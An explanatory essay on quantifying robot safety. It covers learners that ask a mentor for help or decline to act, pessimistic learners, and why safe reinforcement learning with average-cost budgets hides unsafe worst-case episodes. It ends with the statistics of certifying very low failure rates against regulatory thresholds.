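The shares in the third column also give the order of the bound on the total excess risk of catastrophe. That bound falls to 1% after about four months of continuous work if one number describes the state, but takes far longer than the age of the universe if ten are needed. An arm with seven joints needs seven numbers to describe its own position, and more to describe the kitchen and the child. For a million steps, the logarithm left out of the table would also multiply the bounds on regret and excess risk by about 14, which makes even the first row much less reassuring.

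The bounds get worse in higher dimensions because the mentor's answers have to cover the space of possible situations. With points spaced one tenth apart, covering a unit line takes ten points, a unit square takes 100, and a ten-dimensional unit box takes ten billion. The bounds describe the worst case, so a real learner might do much better. The learner in the theorem also starts with no knowledge, and Plaut and colleagues expect that data collected beforehand could improve the bounds significantly. Most robots that learn from demonstrations have such data.

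A harder problem is that the learner has to measure similarity perfectly, which amounts to always recognising an unfamiliar situation. Nobody knows how to build a detector that good. For example, disagreement among versions of a policy was a poor warning sign in Ahmed and Begum's robot tests. The theorem also assumes the learner observes everything relevant, which would include a child behind a cupboard door. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

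Robotics researchers have tried more limited forms of asking for help. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) developed an algorithm that learns to detect and avoid states from which a robot cannot recover alone, and to request help only when it needs it. In their example, an arm has pushed an object off a table. A person can pick the object up, so this is a much milder kind of irreversibility than an injury. According to *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), learned rules for when to ask a person are still limited to a single task.

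Asking the mentor for help also works only if the robot can wait safely until the answer comes. In the theorems, nothing happens while the learner waits. In a kitchen, a robot arm that is already swinging towards a child may hit the child before a remote operator has looked at the screen.

### Doing nothing when nobody can help

Millions of household robots could not each have a human supervisor on call. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) therefore studies a learner that has no mentor but can always decline to act. At each step, the learner either follows a policy that already works well in familiar situations or does nothing. Doing nothing always scores 0, while acting scores at most 1 but can score any negative amount. As in the work with mentors, similar situations have similar scores.

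The algorithm draws a boundary around the familiar situations and does nothing beyond it. It divides the space inside into small cells and acts in each one until the results show that acting there does harm on average, then does nothing in that cell from then on. If situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution, the algorithm's regret compared with the best possible choices grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T.

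Liaw and Plaut also prove two impossibility results. The first concerns learners that act at the first step without checking how unfamiliar the situation is. Suppose the distance from familiar situations is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the average distance, so the average is infinite. If the harm grows in proportion to the distance, the expected loss from that first action is infinite too. Real losses are finite, but their average can still depend mostly on very rare, very bad cases.

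The second result shows that caution has limits. If every situation is far from familiar ones, the learner cannot tell whether acting would always be good or would be disastrous. One test could do more harm than all the later gains could offset, but a learner that never tests gets none of those gains. This is the same problem as Heaven or Hell, except that the learner can decline to choose. Doing nothing is the only safe course, and it makes the robot useless.

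The positive result is weak unless the robot runs for a long time. If one number describes a situation and constants are ignored, the bound on regret over a million steps is about 1.9 million, whereas a robot that never acted would lose at most one million. The bound becomes better than permanent inactivity only after more than 20 million steps.

A more basic objection is that the learner discovers harmful cells by doing harm in them. Liaw and Plaut intend the boundary to allow errors that are bad but not catastrophic. But they acknowledge that any given error stops being catastrophic in their model if the period is long enough, because later rewards can outweigh it. That is reasonable for broken cups, but for a death it reintroduces the assumption that good work can make up for an error, which research on irreversible harm was meant to avoid.

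The model also assumes that doing nothing is safe in every situation. This is roughly true of an arm that is about to pick up a plate, as long as its brakes hold. It is false for a robot that has lifted a frail person halfway out of bed, trapped someone's hand against a worktop, or left a pan on a lit burner. A walking robot may fall if it stops. In such cases the safe time to decline is before the task begins, so the robot has to judge whether it can finish the whole task, not just whether the next movement is familiar.

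### Assuming the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a learner that considers many theories of how the world works. It keeps the most probable theories, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches, say, 95%. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case under these theories. If a mentor seems likely to do much better, or if every policy's worst-case value is zero, the learner lets the mentor act.

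Suppose the robot has never scalded anyone. One theory is that the world works as it really does, except that all rewards stop forever after the first scald. Until someone is scalded, the evidence fits this theory as well as it fits the truth, so observation cannot make the theory less probable relative to the truth. If the robot is pessimistic enough to keep the theory, any action that would cause a scald has a worst case of zero reward, and the robot avoids it. The same argument works for almost any event that has never happened, so the designers do not have to list the disasters they fear.

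The chance that the learner itself ever causes a given unprecedented event is at most

(1 − β) ÷ (c × w),

where β is the share of belief that the learner covers, w is the probability it gave to the true theory at the start, and c is the starting probability of the doom theory divided by w. If c and w are both 1 in 1,000, limiting the chance to one in a million requires covering all but a trillionth of the learner's belief. Supervised practice can help by making the true theory more probable before the robot acts alone.

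This bound covers the learner's whole lifetime, and designers can make it as small as they like by raising β. The learner's performance also eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, while the probability of asking for help goes to zero. But the method needs far too much computation for any realistic robot, and nobody could calculate c or w for a kitchen. The method also protects only against events that have never happened. If the mentor scalds someone and the rewards continue, the learner can reject the theory that made it careful.

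A mentor who acts has one advantage over a supervisor who watches and intervenes. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions that they would never carry out themselves. For example, a parent might not realise that a robot's unusual way of stacking pans is about to bring down a shelf, but would not stack them that way.

Developers can also look for catastrophes before the robot enters a home. A person can label a written or simulated record of a robot's behaviour catastrophic without anyone having been hurt. The developers train a second program to invent situations in which the robot's policy produces such a record, then train the policy not to do so. They repeat this until the second program stops finding failures. If the second program could search every possible situation, a competent learner would end up with no catastrophic behaviour.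 But the number of situations grows exponentially, so the search covers only a small part of them, and finding no failures does not prove that none exist.

This approach also requires that some policy can avoid catastrophe whatever happens. If a child falls against a moving arm, perhaps no policy could have prevented the injury. The people who label the records therefore have to judge whether the robot made a terrible decision, not just whether someone got hurt. A limit on yearly deaths includes both deaths caused by such decisions and deaths that no policy could have prevented.

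### Risk relative to the mentor

Plaut and colleagues' theorems about asking for help limit how much riskier the learner is than its mentor. If a remote operator controlling the robot for a year would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone in the household, a learner could have the same chance and still meet the mathematical standard perfectly, with no regret. In a fleet of 10,000 robots, that would mean about ten deaths a year. For a household of four at equal risk, each person's yearly risk would be 1 in 4,000, which is two and a half times HSE's ceiling for the public.

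Cohen and Hutter's bound limits the learner's own risk in absolute terms, but the designers have to choose the limit, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one in a million to one in a thousand. The bound also leaves out harm the mentor causes while helping.

A maker who relied on these results would therefore need to know how often the mentor causes irreversible harm, and would have to get the maximum tolerable rate from elsewhere. The mentor's rate would depend on how the maker organises the help, since a skilled operator in the room may be much safer than one who watches through a delayed video link. Plaut and colleagues think that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe. If no such mentor exists, they suggest that "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether".

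## A simulation study of policies that are safe on average and unsafe in their worst episodes

Designers can build a tolerance for harm into a robot's training. In constrained reinforcement learning, they set a budget for safety violations, and the robot learns to maximize reward within it. The budget usually applies to the average over many attempts, so a policy can meet it and still far exceed it in some attempts. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) found that violations in the worst tenth of attempts were 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget on three simulated navigation tasks. Stricter training made the robots stop pursuing their task before it made the worst attempts safe.

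### A budget for violations

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer can discourage collisions by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever one occurs. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and is fined for every collision. If trips pay well enough, the car earns the most by driving recklessly and paying the fines. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead picks an acceptable collision rate, and the training program raises the penalty until the car's collision rate falls to that level.

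Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this as the standard way to state safety requirements for learning systems. The robot receives a reward and a cost at every step. If R is the total reward in an episode, meaning one attempt at the task, and C is the total cost, the aim is to

maximise E[R] while keeping E[C] ≤ d,

where E is the average over episodes and d is the budget. Ray and colleagues call the budget "a human-selected hyperparameter", which puts it among the settings that engineers choose before training starts. Nothing in the mathematics favours one value over another.

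Many algorithms solve this problem by maximising E[R] − λ × (E[C] − d), where λ is the penalty for each unit of average cost above the budget d. They raise λ while the average cost is over budget. Two policies with the same average cost lead to the same adjustment, even if one spreads its violations evenly and the other concentrates them in a few disastrous episodes.

Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, applied the idea to a robot arm, with a limit on expected damage. Their example of such a limit for self-driving cars is fewer than 0.1 major accidents per 100 million miles, or 10⁻⁹ per mile. The arm starts with weak torque and gets more as it makes fewer unsafe movements, under the rule

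chance of an unsafe movement × torque limit ≤ damage limit.

Halving the torque therefore lets the arm make unsafe movements twice as often. This rule assumes that damage is proportional to torque, which fits dents in objects better than injuries to people. An arm too weak to break a bone may bump someone many times without causing lasting harm, while a strong one can maim with a single blow.

### Limiting the average, the chance, the tail or every episode

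Tetteh and Fleming give an example of how a low average cost can hide unsafe episodes. Suppose that 90 of a policy's 100 episodes have a cost of 0 and the other 10 have a cost of 100 each. The average cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget. The table shows how this policy fares under four kinds of constraint.

| Constraint | Formula | Result for the example, with d = 25 |
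|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[C] ≤ d | Met: the average is 10 |
| Chance | P(C > d) ≤ δ | Met only if δ is at least 10% |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | CVaR_α(C) ≤ d | Broken for α = 10%: the worst tenth averages 100 |
| Almost sure | P(C ≤ d) = 1 | Broken: ten episodes exceed 25 |

The general formula for CVaR is

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) × ∫ q(u) du, for u from 1 − α to 1,

where q(u) is the cost that a share u of episodes does not exceed. With 100 test episodes and α = 10%, it is the average of the ten most expensive.

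A chance constraint limits how many episodes go over budget but ignores how far over they go, so with a budget of 25, a cost of 26 and a cost of 1,000 count the same. A CVaR constraint limits the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes, so larger overruns count for more. It also implies a chance constraint that at least 90% of episodes stay within budget, because otherwise every episode in the worst tenth would cost more than 25.

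An almost-sure constraint requires every episode to keep its damage within a limit, d. If the damage is injury and d is zero, the constraint rules out any chance of injury. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares this kind of constraint with a limit on average damage in a very simple world. Going left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and going right stops both. If no episode may exceed five units of damage, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If only the average has to stay at five, a policy that goes left with probability 5/6 each time earns the same average reward, but about a third of its episodes exceed five units of damage, and 2.6% reach 20 or more.

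Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) observe in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that almost-sure constraints tend to make policies safer but lower their reward. They also note that chance constraints are hard to train on directly, so researchers often limit the expected number of unsafe steps instead. Limiting the average to 0.1 unsafe steps per episode ensures that at most 10% of episodes contain any, but this limit can be much stricter than necessary. A policy that is unsafe for 100 steps in 1% of its episodes and safe in the rest easily meets the 10% target, yet it averages one unsafe step per episode, ten times the limit.

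In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) used this substitute to train policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small drone. They set δ at 10% per ten-second episode for the humanoid and 5% for the drone. At 360 episodes an hour, a humanoid exactly at its limit would average 36 episodes with a violation every hour. The violations were events such as leaning too far or crouching too low, so that rate may be reasonable in a laboratory, but it would be far too high for injuries.

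The trained humanoid violated its limits much less often than one trained by an ordinary method, but the mathematical guarantee was far weaker than this performance. Mestres and colleagues gave later steps in an episode less weight to make training work better. With the weighting and episode length they used for the humanoid, their formula linking the substitute to the chance constraint caps the chance of a violation at about 300%, which guarantees nothing. They acknowledge that their guarantees are loose and that the experiments did not meet some of the assumptions.

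### The worst tenth of navigation episodes

Tetteh and Fleming used Safety-Gymnasium, a public collection of simulated tasks. In PointGoal1, a simple robot drives to a goal on a flat surface with eight randomly placed hazards. PointGoal2 is a harder version, and in PointButton1 the robot has to reach the right button. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and the robot incurs a cost for every step on which it violates a safety rule, for example by being inside a hazard. The cost budget was 25 per episode, or about 2.5% of the steps in a full episode if the robot breaks one rule at a time.

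The study tested five standard algorithms, which all target only the average cost. Each trained policy was run for 100 episodes, each with a new layout. Each row of the table is an average over one to four training runs.

| Task | Algorithm | Reward | Average cost | Average cost of worst tenth | Worst tenth as a multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
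| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

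Only CPO met the budget for average cost, at 19, but the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139. Those episodes account for about 14 of the 19, so the rest averaged only 5 or 6. Someone who watched a few typical episodes would think the policy much safer than it is.

CPO's policies also earned only about a ninth of the reward that the best algorithms earned on the same task. The three algorithms with the highest rewards all had average costs about twice the budget, which an ordinary test would have revealed. The table therefore contains no policy that performed the task well, met the average budget and failed only in the tail. The results show that an average within budget is poor evidence about the worst episodes, but a developer would have had reason to reject all of these policies without measuring the tail.

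### Stricter constraints on the same tasks

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four ways of making the constraint stricter or more sensitive to the tail:

- Feasibility gating uses a network that predicts whether a violation lies ahead. The robot pursues reward where it can apparently stay safe, and elsewhere tries only to minimise violations.
- Budget as state, an idea from *Saute RL* (2022), gives the robot a running figure for how much of its budget is left. Once it has overspent, it receives a penalty at every step instead of its normal reward.
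- A tail-driven fine rises or falls with the costs of the last ten training episodes, using either the worst of them or their average plus an allowance for how much they vary.
- A quantile critic predicts 32 points on the distribution of future costs for each action the robot could take, and penalises the action according to the highest of them.

The study included 38 training runs, 29 on PointGoal1 and 9 on PointButton1. None of the PointGoal1 policies tested over 100 episodes stayed within the cost budget in its worst tenth of episodes. As the penalty on cost increased, the reward fell towards zero, while the cost in the worst tenth stayed above about 130 and often rose. The PointButton1 runs used only the tail-driven fine and the quantile critic. Their reward was near zero at every setting, and their cost in the worst tenth was between 200 and 420.

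On PointGoal1, a robot that parked outside the hazards would earn no reward and use none of the safety budget. The heavily penalised policies also earned almost no reward, but in their worst episodes they used more than five times the budget. Training had failed to find even the trivial safe policy of parking, so the collapse seems to reflect a weakness of the methods as well as the difficulty of the task.

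*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result on the same Goal task. Its policy had no violations and a reward of 13.56, compared with 21.89 for a policy trained without constraints. Lee and colleagues trained for ten million steps, ten times as long as most of Tetteh and Fleming's runs, and applied CVaR to the worst steps rather than the worst episodes. They also eliminated violations on the Button task, but the reward fell from 24.29 to 2.58.

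These figures come from only the last ten episodes, too few to settle the matter. A policy that went badly wrong in one episode out of ten would still have a 35% chance of completing ten without such a failure. Still, the result suggests that longer training or a different constraint could do better on PointGoal1 than the four approaches did.

### Where controlling the tail worked

The results were much better on four locomotion tasks, in which the simulated robots HalfCheetah, Hopper, Ant and Walker2d earn reward for moving and incur a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming used a method they call OQ-SAC, adapted from *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025). It combines a quantile critic with exploration that favors actions that might have both high reward and low cost. The table compares it with SAC-Lagrangian, which controls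 only the average cost.

| Task | OQ-SAC: reward | OQ-SAC: worst tenth | SAC-Lagrangian: reward | SAC-Lagrangian: worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 |

OQ-SAC kept the worst tenth of episodes within 25 in every training run on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, and in four of five runs on Walker2d, where the fifth reached 28.3. On HalfCheetah, its reward was about an eighth lower than SAC-Lagrangian's.

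The sophisticated parts of OQ-SAC may not have been necessary. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, versions without the tail penalty or without the special exploration also stayed within budget in every run. SAC-Lagrangian also stayed within budget in single runs on these two tasks when Tetteh and Fleming trained it to an average of 10 or 5 instead of 25. Training to a lower average can therefore sometimes control the tail without measuring it.

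OQ-SAC failed on all four navigation tasks that Tetteh and Fleming gave it. On one of them, PointPush1, its average cost of 20 was within budget, but its cost in the worst tenth of episodes was 204.

Tetteh and Fleming's explanation is that a method can control the tail when episodes that are both safe and rewarding are common. When they looked more closely at individual policies, 100% of HalfCheetah episodes and 99.5% of Walker2d episodes were within budget, and these typically earned high rewards. On PointButton1 only 7% of episodes were safe, though some of those also earned high rewards. On PointGoal2 the safe episodes earned almost no reward.

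This partly restates the result, since a policy whose worst tenth of episodes is within budget must be safe in at least 90% of them. Tetteh and Fleming suggest a reason why safe episodes are easier to produce in locomotion. Hazards in navigation may lie where the robot has to go, so a penalty for danger also discourages progress, whereas a running robot can avoid a violation by running a little slower. If this is right, the result is discouraging for kitchen robots, because a separate safety function can already cap an arm's speed, while the harder problem of working among people and objects resembles navigation.

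The researchers varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, with one training run for each number. With one, four and eight hazards, the reward stayed near 27, while the cost in the worst tenth of episodes rose from 40.9 to 82.3 and 176.9. With sixteen, the reward fell to 6.8 and the cost in the worst tenth reached 397.2. The run with two hazards broke the pattern. Its reward was slightly negative and its worst-tenth cost was 116.2, even though 94% of its episodes were within budget. The worst tenth was over budget even with a single hazard, so the experiment did not find a number of hazards at which the task becomes safe.

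### From one in ten to one in a million

No harm in these simulations is irreversible. Lee and colleagues point out that a violation neither ends the episode nor changes what happens next, so a robot can spend 139 steps inside hazards and then continue to its goal. A count of steps also doesn't measure how severe a real accident would be. An arm that strikes a child's eye once does more harm than one that rests against the child's sleeve for 139 steps.

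For a harm that either happens or doesn't, CVaR also adds less than it seems to. Let C be 1 if someone dies during an episode and 0 otherwise, and let p be the chance of a death. If p is smaller than α, the worst share α of episodes includes all the deaths and some harmless episodes, so

CVaR_α(C) = p ÷ α.

A limit of d on this quantity is the same as a limit of α × d on the chance of death, so averaging over the worst tenth of episodes instead of all of them only rescales the limit.

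CVaR is more informative when the size of the harm varies. For the possibly faulty software update described earlier, the expected number of harms is 20, but the CVaR, the average in the worst 1% of cases, is about 2,000. A regulator worried about many deaths from a shared cause could reasonably limit the CVaR.

The failure rates that matter for deaths are also far below the one in ten that this tail covers. Suppose that one navigation episode in 1,000 goes wrong at every step and has a total cost of 1,000, while the rest have a cost of zero. The worst tenth then averages only 10, so the policy passes with a budget of 25. A test of 100 episodes would have a 90% chance of including no failed episode.

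Estimating CVaR at a rarer level takes more episodes. Tetteh and Fleming's estimates average ten episodes out of 100, which is already a small sample. To average ten episodes at a level of one in a million, testers would have to run ten million. If each episode were a five-minute household task, a single robot would need 95 years of continuous work. The example fleet of 10,000 robots could finish in about three and a half days of continuous work, but if the ten worst episodes were fatal accidents, the test would kill ten people.

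Testing in simulation avoids the deaths, and computers are fast enough for some of the testing. Ten million episodes of 1,000 steps are 10¹⁰ steps, about 13 times as many as Mestres and colleagues used to train their drone. Testing for a one-in-a-billion chance of harm would take about 13,000 times as many steps as the drone's training. Deliberately sampling rare events can reduce these numbers, but it cannot correct a simulator whose violation rates do not track those of real robots, as on the ManiGuard benchmark.

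Training also adds uncertainty, because the same method can produce a safe policy in one run and an unsafe one in another, as it did on Walker2d. Most of the results rest on three runs, and three successes out of three are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a method that fails in 63% of runs. Tetteh and Fleming also caution that at least one method controlled the tail on every locomotion task and none did on any navigation task, so they cannot separate the effect of safe episodes being common from other differences between the two kinds of task.

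### A planner that takes its tolerance from the user

A robot can also calculate CVaR before it moves, using a model of what might go wrong instead of past episodes. Thakker, Patnaik and colleagues built such a planner for exploring other worlds in *Risk-Guided Diffusion* (2025). A signal can take nearly 50 minutes to reach a robot on a moon such as Europa or Enceladus, so the robot cannot rely on a human to stop it in time.

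A neural network proposes a path from camera images. A separate physical model then estimates how hard the terrain is to cross. Because the robot's map is uncertain, the model produces a range of possible difficulties for each path, and the planner calculates the CVaR of that range. A path counts as safe only if

CVaR ≤ γ,

where γ is what Thakker and colleagues call a "user-defined risk-tolerance threshold".

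The network refines a path in many small steps, and the planner checks the path against the risk threshold at each step. Early on, the planner discards a path that is too risky and draws another. Later, it moves the path back towards the previous version, which had passed the check. In the last steps, it shortens the path towards standing still, assuming that a stationary robot is safe.

Thakker and colleagues tested the planner on a four-legged robot at a site in California that imitates the surface of Mars. They counted a safety failure when the robot fell or stepped on a high-risk hazard. Adding the planner's risk check to the same network cut the failure rate from 30% to 6.67% of trials on easy ground, and from 48.57% to 14.28% on hard ground. The robot reached its goal almost as often with the check as without it, in 66.67% of easy trials compared with 70%, and in 23.07% of hard trials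 compared with 25.92%.

In simulation, a simpler filter that cut off each path just before the first predicted collision also eliminated safety failures. The robot reached its goal in 46.67% of trials with this filter and 50% with the full planner. The failures on real ground show that a path can satisfy the threshold in the model and still end in a fall. Calculating CVaR doesn't require millions of trials, as counting past accidents does, but the result depends on the map and the physical model being right.

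The planner works the same way for any value of γ the user sets. A low value makes the robot reject most paths and stand still more often, and a high value lets it take paths that may wreck it. A space agency can choose γ by comparing the price of the robot with the value of what it might discover, but the owner of a kitchen robot would be choosing the level of risk to a child.

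## A proposal to certify robots against a stated failure rate

A regulator, rather than the owner, could set the tolerance by choosing a maximum failure rate for a type of robot and requiring the maker to prove that its robots stay below it. One such standard, proposed by He and colleagues, is called provable probabilistic safety. The proof is difficult because testing alone can't establish failure rates as low as those needed when a failure could kill someone, and the methods that shorten testing rely on a simulator whose own errors would have to be smaller than the rate in question.

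### What the maker would have to prove

The proposal starts from scenarios. A scenario x is a sequence of events, such as one plate-stacking task during which a child walks in. The function f(x) is 1 if the scenario ends in a safety failure and 0 if it doesn't. How often each scenario occurs depends on the robot's behaviour, φ, and on its surroundings, π, which include the people, the furniture and the lighting. The residual risk is the average of f over all scenarios, and the maker has to prove that

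E[f(x)] < θ,

where θ is a threshold fixed in advance. If three tasks in ten million end in a failure, the residual risk is 3 × 10⁻⁷ per task, and the robot meets a θ of 10⁻⁶. The maker then improves the robot, proves a lower figure and reduces θ.

He and colleagues prefer this to a proof that the robot is safe in every scenario. Such proofs exist for simple systems, but the computation may grow exponentially with the size of the network. To avoid missing any danger, the proof methods also treat many harmless situations as dangerous. And a single exception makes the claim of safety false, whereas an average can stay below θ despite a few exceptions.

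They also reject relying on simulation alone. Simulated robots and kitchens differ from real ones, so the failure rate in simulation can be far below the real rate, for example, if nobody thought to simulate flour on the camera lens. Testing real robots avoids this problem, but it is slow and expensive and puts people in danger.

The proposed proof therefore adds allowances to the simulated result. It succeeds if

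simulated failure rate + sampling error + robot error + surroundings error < θ.

The sampling error comes from running a limited number of simulations. The other two allowances cover the differences between the simulated and real robot, and between the simulated and real surroundings. Suppose θ is 10⁻⁷ per task, the simulated rate is 2 × 10⁻⁸, and the three allowances are 1 × 10⁻⁸, 3 × 10⁻⁸ and 3 × 10⁻⁸. The total is 9 × 10⁻⁸, which is below θ, so the robot passes.

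Reducing θ step by step carries its own risk. He and colleagues write that measuring the residual risk can help to select a "feasible and acceptable" threshold, but a feasible threshold may not be acceptable. If a maker can prove only a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, there will be pressure to call that rate acceptable, and the families who buy the first robots will bear the risk while the maker works on the next version.

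### Where the thresholds come from

He and colleagues don't propose a θ for household robots. The three thresholds they quote, for cars, aircraft and robots that handle objects, concern very different harms.

The proposal describes 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population" as a crash rate for self-driving cars, citing Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* It is actually a death rate. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, give it as the yearly risk of death per person that half of a group of Chinese respondents accepted. In a country of 1.4 billion people, it would permit 700 deaths a year. Most crashes kill nobody, so the same number applied to crashes would be a much stricter limit.

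The proposal's source for 10⁻⁹ per flight hour is a European specification for small aeroplanes, not airliners. In the American counterpart, the FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011), that limit on catastrophic failure conditions applies only to the top class, typically commuter aircraft. The limit for a typical single-engine aeroplane of up to 6,000 pounds is 10⁻⁶. The FAA derived it in the same way as the airliner target, but from a worse safety record. It started with about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours in poor visibility, attributed a tenth of these accidents to aircraft systems, and divided the resulting rate among ten failure conditions. The tolerable rate for losing an aircraft therefore varies by a factor of a thousand even within aviation.

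The figure of 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects comes from Howe and Liu's 2025 *Science Robotics* article, "How reliable is robotic manipulation in the real world?" Because the figure is given per item, it seems to refer to dropped or misplaced goods rather than injuries.

None of these is a probability per scenario, which is what θ has to be. Suppose that a robot does 24,000 five-minute tasks a year for a household of four, and that any fatal accident kills one of them. Keeping each person's yearly risk to 5 × 10⁻⁷ then requires a θ of

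4 × 5 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ 24,000 ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹¹ per task.

If a regulator borrowed the manipulation figure instead and applied it to deaths, the robot could kill someone every five months.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose that a robot completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p per trial, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

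(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 50 trials it gives 6%, close to the exact 5.8%. One statistical method that He and colleagues recommend reduces to the same calculation when every sampled scenario is safe.

The rule works for hours as well as trials if the failure rate is constant. The last column of the table is for the example fleet of 10,000 robots, each running 2,000 hours a year.

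| Rate to demonstrate, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One robot, running continuously | Example fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years | 8 weeks |
| 5 × 10⁻⁸ (matches HSE's public ceiling) | 60 million | 6,800 years | 3 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 150 years |

These figures assume no failures during the test. With one failure, demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour takes about 4.7 million hours instead of 3 million. A robot that only just meets the target will probably fail the 3-million-hour test, because it has a 95% chance of at least one failure in that time. Even a robot with a tenth of the target failure rate has only a 74% chance of finishing the test without a failure.

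The same arithmetic applies to cars. American drivers cause about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving car would have to drive roughly 270 million miles without a death to show that it does no worse. Science News' *When it comes to self-driving cars, what's safe enough?* describes a 2016 study that put the requirement at hundreds of millions of miles, or perhaps billions.

Software engineers recognised the problem long before robots had learned policies. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that a single copy of the software would take an average of 1.14 million years to fail, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

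They also examined two ways around the problem. One is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would reach the required rate after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years of testing.

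The other is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about once in several billion hours. But if they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failures, and the testers, assuming independence, would estimate a failure rate several hundred times too low. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts.

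Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a program with a clean record will keep it. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a program will run for another s hours after t hours without a failure is

t ÷ (t + s).

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failing has an even chance of running another thousand without failing. To have an even chance of running a billion hours without failing, it must first run a billion without failing. Repairs also bring diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures appear early, and those that remain cause failures only rarely. In tests of one command and control system, nearly twelve times as much testing lengthened the average time to failure less than fourfold.

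Computers have become much faster since then. If 10,000 processors each simulate a robot at a thousand times its real speed, they complete 3 billion hours in under two weeks. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that very long simulated tests are now feasible, but point out that confidence then depends on factors such as whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether the program that judges the results is correct. They also deny ever having set a numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate, and say the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. When the evidence falls short, they think the regulator should either refuse the system or openly accept a weaker requirement as a political decision about risk.

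### Evidence from before the test

A maker usually has some evidence before testing begins, such as simulations, experience with similar robots or an analysis of the design. Bayesian inference combines this evidence with test results, but an assessor can decide the outcome in advance by choosing a convenient prior. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies a conservative version to self-driving cars. The assessor states only a limited belief that the evidence can justify, and the calculation assumes the least favourable prior consistent with that belief.

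For example, assessors might be 90% confident before any testing that a kitchen robot causes irreversible harm at most once in 100 million hours. They want to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in a million. In the least favourable case, there is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly 10⁻⁸ and a 10% chance that it is just above 10⁻⁶, where a bad robot is hardest to tell from a good one. After n hours without harm, the odds in the robot's favour are

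(0.9 ÷ 0.1) × exp((10⁻⁶ − 10⁻⁸) × n).

Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and reaching it takes about 750,000 hours instead of 3 million. Assessors who begin with 50% confidence need almost the full 3 million.

Prior evidence can save a good deal of testing, but only for people who are already nearly convinced that the system is reliable enough. Even with 90% prior confidence in a rate of 10⁻¹¹ failures per hour, demonstrating the airliner figure of 10⁻⁹ would take about 750 million hours, which is impractical. Littlewood and Strigini found that someone who can test for only a thousand hours, and wants an even chance that the system will run for a million hours without failure, must essentially believe at the start that it will.

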